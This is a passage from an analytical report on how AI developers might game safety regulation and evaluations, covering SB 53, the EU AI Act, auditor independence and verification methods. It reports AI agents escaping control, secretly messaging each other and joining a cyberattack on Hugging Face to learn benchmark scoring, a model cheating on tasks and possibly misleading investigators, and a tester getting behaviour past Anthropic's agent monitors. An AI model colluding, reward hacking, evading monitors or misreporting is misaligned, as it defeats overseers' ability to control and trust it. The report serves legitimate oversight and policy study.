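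Companies sometimes also ask for stricter rules. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI was already strengthening its own monitoring, so the rule would have required relatively little extra work from the company, though it would still have closed a gap that OpenAI's own conduct had exposed.

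### Keeping products out of Europe

A developer can also avoid a law by staying out of the market. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle both images and text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The Llama 4 licence does not let people or companies based in the EU use its multimodal models. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in Europe in 2024 and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

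These decisions are weak evidence of how developers will respond to the 10²⁵ threshold. Apple's dispute was about competition, and Meta's was largely about personal data. Withdrawal also serves the aims of those laws better than the aims of a law meant to prevent catastrophes. A company that keeps a product out of Europe stops collecting Europeans' data through it. But a criminal elsewhere can still use a dangerous model to attack a European hospital, and anyone can copy a model once its weights are public.

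### Nvidia's chips

Nvidia had a much stronger reason to stay under a legal limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export AI chips to China if they had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

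Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. Within about a month, the company was offering China the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 but slower links to other chips. It later offered the H800, which had the same processing score as the H100 but slower links.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Treatment for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence required from October 2022 |
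| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until the rules of October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until the rules of October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, when the government required a licence |

The redesign worked because the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits. Slow links between chips make it harder to train one model on thousands of them, but good engineers can work around much of this problem. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model it built R1 on.

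In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and relied on the processing score and on processing power per unit of chip area. The new rules covered the A800 and H800. They also created a lighter requirement to notify the government that could apply to chips scoring 2,400 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Since the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia restored it to 900. It also gave the H20 more memory than the original H100 had, and the extra memory is useful for running a trained model.

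In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. A few months later the government changed course and agreed to grant licences.

The case shows how quickly a company can adapt when a large market depends on a numerical limit, but it concerns a chipmaker under export controls, and AI developers may not treat compute thresholds the same way. Nvidia sold its first redesigned chip for nearly a year before the rules changed. In 2025 the US government acted faster by writing to the company about a particular chip, much as the European Commission can designate a particular model below its compute threshold.

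Nvidia was also easy to catch because it published its chips' specifications and buyers could test the chips. A developer that distils a model to get under 10²⁵ operations can keep its training records private, so the Commission might take much longer to notice than the Commerce Department did.

### Alleged breaches in California

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI breached SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

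OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed.

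The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI says it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it in the document that accompanied the release, and then relied on an uncertain test to show that the rule did not apply. OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but a company that wanted to game SB 53 could do the same. The dispute would have been easier to settle if OpenAI had clarified the framework before it had test results for a particular model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a developer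 beyond following its own plan and describing it honestly.

The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in a case that centred on the Hugging Face attack. The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

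The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and of breaking its own internal policies. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI told the state that, by its own count, it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this does not mean there were 80 cyberattacks.

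The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. In reply to subpoenas, the company allegedly provided little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened and dealt constructively with the attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also complains that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's conduct before the attack looks more like carelessness than gaming, but withholding records would make gaming harder to detect.

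### What it costs to get caught

The earlier calculation about blocked releases becomes simpler if a company keeps the benefit of gaming even when a regulator catches it. Let *B* be the benefit, *p* the chance that a regulator detects and punishes the conduct, *F* the penalty, and *C* any other costs, such as legal fees and lost trust. Gaming pays when

*B* > *pF* + *C*.

For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, so a 10% chance of punishment would make the expected fine $120 million. If a new model would add 5% to the company's revenue, or $2 billion a year, and honest testing would delay it by a month, the company could avoid losing about $167 million in revenue by gaming the test. Gaming the test would be profitable if the other costs were below $47 million. If there were no other costs, the chance of punishment would have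 to be about 14% to remove the gain.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The same company would face these penalties:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a 10% chance | Chance of punishment needed to remove a $167 million gain |
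|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | $120 million | About 14% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53, 100 violations | $100 million | $10 million | No chance is high enough |

California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to match the European maximum, so how a court counts violations can matter more than the cap. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant under other laws. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million users OpenAI had misled as a violation, each company could owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order could force changes that cost far more than a fine.

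The European figure probably overstates the deterrent, because 3% is the maximum fine and signatories to the code can expect smaller ones. If signing halved the fine, the expected penalty in the example would fall to $60 million. Politics may reduce it further, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. But the Commission can also restrict access to a model. If Europe brought in a quarter of the company's revenue, losing all of that revenue for three months would cost $2.5 billion, about twice the maximum fine.

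Nobody knows how likely punishment is, but it is probably less likely for gaming than for the incidents that have drawn regulators' attention so far, because gaming is harder to notice. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken into its systems, but no victim is likely to complain when a developer stops a capability test early or understates its training compute. An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urges the EU to develop ways to check their compute figures and test results.

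Until regulators can do that, they will depend heavily on people inside the companies. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. In the example, raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 15% would make gaming unprofitable under the European fine but would make almost no difference under California's cap.

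## Who runs the test, who pays and what they may see

Outside evaluators could make regulators less dependent on whistleblowers, but only if the evaluators can report results that a developer dislikes. Alfour doubts they can. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who pays them and what the public learns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues more hopefully that outsiders can do credible work if they have the same access as employees and agree on the terms beforehand.

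Evaluators publish unwelcome results, including the 211 adverse findings in the Belfer study. But nobody can count the findings they softened, or the ones they missed because a developer withheld something from them.

### Most tests are the developer's own

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations reported in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal, and the other 166 or so came from a small group of outsiders, many of whom worked for several developers. Developers funded some of these outsiders, and much of the remaining money came from a few philanthropies, companies and governments.

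The mapping counts a short quiz and a month of expert testing equally, and it covers only what developers chose to cite and what funders disclosed. The 68% therefore describes the evidence that developers put before the public, and the share of all testing that is internal could be higher or lower. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used their control over publicity to promote somewhat frightening results when it suited them, which makes evaluators look like part of a marketing campaign.

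Internal testing lets the developer, who knows the model best, test it throughout training, but the developer's measurements may drift in the direction that saves it money. There is evidence of this from banking. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate how likely its borrowers were to default, and a lower estimate meant that it needed less capital. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans under the old and new systems within the same bank, and loans from different banks to the same firm.

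Where the banks' own estimates set the capital requirement, loans defaulted at rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Underreporting of risk was worse at banks that gained more from it, even though supervisors had to approve the banks' models before use.

Like banks, AI developers measure their own risk by complex methods that outsiders struggle to repeat, and a low result can save them money. Researchers could eventually check the banks' figures because borrowers either repay or default within a few years, but no such record will show whether a developer underestimated the chance of a biological attack. The incentives also differ because a bank's capital requirement followed automatically from its estimate, while an AI developer often decides for itself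 what a test result requires. The clue from interest rates may apply better to AI, since a developer that sells a model's hacking skills to customers while reporting weak ones to a regulator would contradict itself in a similar way.

### Who pays the outsiders

Outside evaluators can also have financial reasons to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an assessor may rely on regular contracts from one developer, own shares in it or hope to work there later.

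The best evidence that such incentives matter, and that changing them helps, comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

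Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between firms cannot explain the improvement.

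The trial changed several things together, and its results do not show how much random assignment, central payment or rechecking would achieve alone. Each would also be harder to copy in AI:

- **Rechecking.** A second engineer can measure the same chimney. A second AI evaluator would need the same access as the first, and two honest teams may get different scores because one is better at elicitation.
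- **Random assignment.** Gujarat had many auditors to draw from. Only a few organisations are qualified to test frontier models, and most of them already know the developers.
- **Central payment.** Gujarat's audits were compulsory. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can decline the test.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a pool. An independent non-profit would choose the assessors and pay them from it. At 2025 spending levels, they expected each leading company to contribute $10 million to $50 million.

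METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, but it still depends on them for access to unreleased models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, but donors cannot provide that access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily and so "you have to stay on their good side". A central pool would free other evaluators from depending on developers' money, but they would still depend on developers for access.

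### Time, usage caps and secrecy

Some outside evaluators get no time with a model before its release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. Several told Axios in July 2026 that they now had much less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use stops them from running large tests.

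A cap on how many attempts an evaluator can run at once can produce a low score even if everyone is honest. Suppose an evaluator has a week to test a model on 50 hacking tasks, each attempt takes two hours, and the cap is four attempts at once. The evaluator can make 336 attempts, enough for six per task. A model with a 5% chance of success on a given task would fail all six attempts about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence would take 59 failed attempts per task, or about two months of testing. A developer that wanted a reassuring report could therefore make one more likely by keeping the cap low, even while cooperating in every other way.

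Developers have real reasons to limit access. An evaluator may learn trade secrets, and a thief could steal them from the evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep their test questions private. When an evaluator sends those questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to record them and then train its next model to fail them.

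Control over publication affects what the public learns from this work. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the embedded evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. Evaluators have begun to ask for minimum terms. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites proposals from the AI Evaluator Forum on access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Forum's conditions for embedded work also include full editorial control. A small evaluator may find it hard to insist on these terms if the developer can invite someone else.

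### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Each source can expose gaps in the others. For example, a policy may require a team to review every alarm, but the logs may show that nobody opened some of them, and an engineer may explain why. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessment can be safer for the developer than remote testing, because the evaluators use company laptops and sensitive material stays in the building.

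METR carried out the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, in March 2026, and the second, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI that summer. The table compares their terms with those of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader exercise that was not embedded.

| Exercise in 2026 | People and time | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One-month assessment window | The companies' most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | METR did not need the companies' approval, but the report omits some supporting context without marking each gap |
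| Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | One person, three weeks | Part of the internal monitoring and security systems; staff | Anthropic received the full 26-page report; METR published a short account in March and more detail in May |
| OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face | Three people, six days | About 1,300 agent transcripts; the agents' messages; nine researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the work |

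At Anthropic, METR's David Rein tried to get past the systems that monitor the company's own agents for harmful behaviour. METR (2026) reports that he found several new weaknesses. Some agent activity was not monitored at all, and he could reliably get behaviour past the monitors that they should have flagged. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws within a day. Rein concluded that the monitoring would miss some attacks by a badly misaligned model but detect others, and so would very likely catch the model within days or weeks.

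He also found that Anthropic's agents were poor at planning such attacks, partly because they knew little about the monitoring. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report. An outsider testing the model through a remote connection could not have checked those claims, because they concerned the company's systems as well as the model. Some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to guess without knowing how Anthropic's infrastructure worked.

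### What a test of the finished model would have missed

In the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 of them did so. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

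Even skilled outside testers examining a finished model would probably have missed this. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend for production, so no test before a public release would have covered it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had published a summary of its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the ExploitGym runs began. Testing Sol alone could have shown that it would cheat on an impossible task, but not what hundreds of agents would do together on OpenAI's internal network.

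The attack also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported its monitors missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these cyber evaluations. The reported figure could have been accurate for the activity it covered, and an embedded evaluator could have asked which activity that was. Rein had found the same kind of gap at Anthropic four months earlier.

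It is harder to say whether an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. An evaluator could have found that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. But OpenAI had already continued after one warning, and a second warning from an outsider with no power to halt the work might have changed little.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, no longer sees public release as the important barrier against harm. Apollo wants outsiders to review training runs as well as finished models. An evaluator could then compare versions of a model saved during training and notice if a worrying behaviour appeared and later stopped showing.

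### Capture, secrecy and dependence

Evaluators who work closely with a company may start to protect the relationship. In a footnote to its report on the attack, METR says its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. It had little to gain by admitting this influence, so the admission is good evidence that the pressure exists, though it doesn't show how much the report changed. OpenAI paid no fee, so the Gujarat reforms to auditors' pay would not have removed the pressure.

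OpenAI also had a large say in what METR investigated. It set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI at first offered two days on site, although METR had said, according to The Decoder, that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

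After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and raised the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300, though it did not have to. The extra visits corrected at least one mistake. The investigators had thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI's cooperation improved the report, but a company with more to hide could have allowed only the original two days and still announced an independent investigation.

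Secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to check the evaluators. After the Anthropic exercise, only some of Rein's colleagues saw his report, and only in redacted form. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers can't verify it.

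Some agreements could let developers hide more. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, which might persuade more developers to take part. Suppose reviewers examine ten developers and find serious problems at five, and four of those five block publication. The public would see six reports, only one of them adverse, and would think that one developer in six had a serious problem when the true figure was one in two. Developers can get a similar effect by inviting reviewers only when they expect good news.

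The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to analyse it with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the agents' point of view and made their behaviour sound more innocent than it was. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it on purpose. OpenAI also limited how fast the team could work, raising the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million over the three visits. If the average transcript were five million tokens long, one pass through all 1,300 would take nearly three hours at the lower limit and about 16 minutes at the higher one.

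Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. That should ease the shortage of qualified evaluators and make it more practical to rotate them. But as long as developers choose their own evaluators, having more options also makes it easier to avoid a strict one.

Openness to outside review can also put a careful developer at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer that lets outsiders examine its failures may likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk that rivals can avoid by keeping outsiders out. Apollo Research argues that outside review of training works only if it becomes the norm, not if one cooperative developer agrees to it once.

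## Which evaluation rules make gaming harder

An independent evaluator with good access can still report a misleading score if the developer chooses which model to hand over, knows the tasks in advance, or picks the scoring rule afterwards. Rules about how a test is run can prevent much of this. Much of the evidence about such rules comes from cars, fairness audits and resold AI models, so it only partly applies to tests of dangerous capability.

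### Proof that the tested model is the deployed one

A developer can give evaluators a weak model and then sell a stronger one. To prevent this, the evaluator can record a hash of the tested weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. The developer then has to show that its product runs on weights with the same hash. But the developer could compute the hash from one file and serve customers from another, so the proof has to come from the machine that runs the model for customers.

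In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest using trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights are running. When they ran a small Llama model this way on one chip, total output fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, and the first word of each answer took about 16% longer to arrive. The larger obstacle is that developers would have to install the system and everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

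Without such hardware, an outsider has to infer which model is running from its answers. Most research on this concerns companies that resell access to openly available models and may secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on large models, but it failed when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are much better evidence, but many providers don't disclose them. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

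*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a newer method that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable each answer would be if that model had written it:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. For each token, *s* is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it), and *H* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the surprisal expected at that point. Genuine answers should score near zero. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore first adjusts the assumed temperature, which controls randomness, until the scores balance around zero. If too many answers still score above 3, another model probably wrote some of them.

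In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests gave the method at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that substituted 10% of its answers. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits, and the requests cost less than $0.16. In one setting, however, it almost never detected that a provider was using the model's previous release.

The method requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for the most advanced models. An evaluator could instead save the test answers and compare them with the public product's, but honest developers often add safeguards before release, which also change the answers. Evaluators may also want to test a version without refusals, which would differ from the product by design. A workable rule would therefore require the developer to submit both versions and document the training that separates them. Even then, the developer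 could give the model better tools after the test.

### Secret and rotating tasks

A company that knows what a regulator will look for can fix only that. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters uncovered in 2025. Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements. It repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, which helped it avoid a crackdown without paying to vet advertisements systematically. An AI developer could similarly train a model to fail the published questions in a weapons test.

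Secret tasks can expose this. Suppose an evaluator writes 200 tasks, publishes a random half and keeps the rest secret. The model solves 20% of the public tasks and 45% of the secret ones. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.064.

The gap of 0.25 is therefore about 3.9 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap that large in either direction would occur about once in 10,000 tests. With only 20 tasks in each set, the standard error rises to 0.143 and the same gap is about 1.8 standard errors, which would occur by chance about once in 12 tests. Detecting smaller gaps takes many more tasks. To distinguish a score of 20% from one of 30% at three standard errors, the evaluator would need about 330 tasks in each set.

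A much lower score on the public tasks than on the secret ones is hard to explain innocently, because public tasks that leak into the training data by accident should raise the model's score. But evaluators can only use this comparison to detect tampering with particular questions. If the developer trained the model to fail at virology in general, the model might score 20% on both sets, and the evaluator would see no gap.

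The developer may record private test tasks during a test, and the evaluator then needs new ones. Writing them takes expert time, and changing the tasks makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's.

An evaluator can also hide its questions among others. Godinot and colleagues developed a protocol that does this for audits of whether a yes-or-no classifier treats two groups equally. In an ordinary audit of 400 cases, divided evenly between the groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. Under the protocol, the company answers a much larger set of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of them, using cryptography to keep the company from learning which ones.

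The auditor also includes *k* check questions whose true answers it already knows. If the company changes *m* of *N* answers, and each check question has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the company is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*N*)^*k*.

With five check questions and *q* = 0.8, changing two answers out of 400 carries a 2% risk of getting caught. If the company must instead answer 2,000 questions without knowing which 400 count, changing about 220 answers would make it at least 95% sure of passing but raise the risk to about 37%. The deterrent may be weaker than this, because fewer than 220 changes might be enough. In simulations, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it did little when one of the groups was very small.

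Answering five times as many questions adds little time to a multiple-choice quiz but a lot to hacking tasks that take hours each. The auditor must also get the true answers to its check questions from another source, such as the product that customers use, because otherwise a model that fails everything will look consistent.

### A required minimum of elicitation

A rule can also set a minimum level of effort for the test. It could require the developer to test a version of the model without refusals, give it the tools a capable attacker would use, allow it a set number of attempts, and train it on some worked examples. Such training has often recovered hidden abilities in experiments.

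OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) supports strong elicitation and calls avoidable shortfalls "a measurement failure". It cites cyber tests by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the tests did not measure the models' full capability. OpenAI recommends reporting such scores as lower bounds.

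It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and works 2% of the time, an attacker who can keep making independent attempts will spend an average of $2,500 per success. A developer could present the 2% success rate as reassuring, but a regulator who saw the expected cost would know that many criminals could afford the attack.

OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent. This is a reasonable minimum because customers use Codex, though a skilled attacker may build a better agent. OpenAI also warns that testing safeguards with too large a budget can overstate the danger. That is true, but a developer could use the warning to object to almost any demanding test.

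The main weakness of a fixed minimum is that developers may do only that much. It will also go out of date as tools improve. A better rule would require the evaluator to continue until extra effort no longer raises the score, or to state that the score was still rising when the budget ran out. In the cyber example, that meant using ten times as many tokens, so the rule could be expensive.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to publish their reasons for believing that they have drawn out a model's abilities. Outside experts would review those reasons, and development would stop if the reasons were inadequate. This would prevent a developer from using a rushed test as evidence of safety.

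### Unannounced and repeated testing

A developer can change a model after it passes a test. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this problem for models that make yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people. Yan and Zhang assume that the company answers honestly during the audit. Afterwards, it may switch to any model of the same type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could ask those again. They call an audit manipulation-proof if no such switch could move the measure of fairness far from the auditor's estimate.

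With some types of model, an auditor can work out every decision by asking about only a few. Suppose a lender approves everyone above a single income cutoff, and the auditor has a list of 1,000 applicants ranked by income. The auditor can ask about the middle applicant, then about the middle of whichever half contains the cutoff, and keep halving the list until it finds the cutoff, which takes at most ten questions. If the lender keeps using a single cutoff, it then can't change its decision about anyone on the list without contradicting an earlier answer.

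If the model can produce any combination of decisions, an auditor can't use some of its decisions to predict the others. In Yan and Zhang's example, an auditor checks a random half of one group and accurately estimates the group's approval rate. The company can then change its decisions about the other half, shifting that rate by up to 50 percentage points.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proved that when a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions protects an auditor better than random sampling. In its experiments on common models for tabular data, more flexible models were easier to manipulate. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) concludes from this line of work that strategic manipulation is "fundamentally unavoidable", but that claim is too strong for a model as simple as the lender's cutoff.

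These proofs assume fixed yes-or-no answers and an auditor who knows what type of model the company uses. They do not apply directly to language models, which give long answers that vary from one attempt to the next. But language models are also very flexible, and developers can train them to behave differently when a password is present. Better questions are therefore unlikely to make up for a lack of access, and Godinot and colleagues also conclude that regulators need more than a model's answers.

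A company can also falsify its answers during the audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that an auditor who relies on a single interface cannot detect falsified answers that meet the required standard. The company knows the questions and how the answers will be measured, so it can answer as a compliant model would. The auditor needs a second source of answers, and an ordinary customer account can provide one if the company does not know the auditor is using it.

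Repeated surprise tests make it riskier for a developer to game an evaluation with a temporary change. If each test has a 20% chance of exposing a switched model, five independent tests have a 67% chance of exposing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Repetition also helps when nobody has cheated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. It warns that repeating a test takes substantial time and computing power, and may require a near-identical model and full details of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

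Evaluators who test through customer accounts may miss abilities that refusals hide, and they cannot reach internal models. Surprise tests of those models would require standing access to the company's systems, which only a law or a contract can guarantee.

### Volkswagen and the road test

Car regulators faced a similar problem. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on during it. On the road, the cars polluted far more. The software could recognise the test because it took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a set pattern.

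The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, uncovered the discrepancy with researchers at West Virginia University. They expected American diesels to be fairly clean, but when they drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board, they found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the US limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law.

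The European Union wrote on-road testing into its approval rules for new cars in 2016. Traffic, weather and drivers vary, so the car's software has no fixed pattern to recognise. Road tests also catch cars that pollute more on the road than in the laboratory for reasons other than cheating software, and a regulator can act on the measured pollution without proving fraud. As a concession to manufacturers, however, the rules at first let new diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

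An AI evaluator could similarly place test tasks inside realistic work, using accounts that look like any other customer's. This would be harder than buying a car and measuring its exhaust, because a dangerous ability may not show in ordinary use and outsiders cannot buy an unreleased model. The model may also detect the test, as many recent models do, even if the developer does not know about it.

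### Scoring rules fixed in advance

How an evaluator treats cheating can change a result more than any other choice. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on many tasks, and METR calculated the result in three ways:

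| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these as "a robust measurement" of Sol's capabilities. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR based its overall view of the model partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the failure of the independent measurement made METR more dependent on OpenAI.

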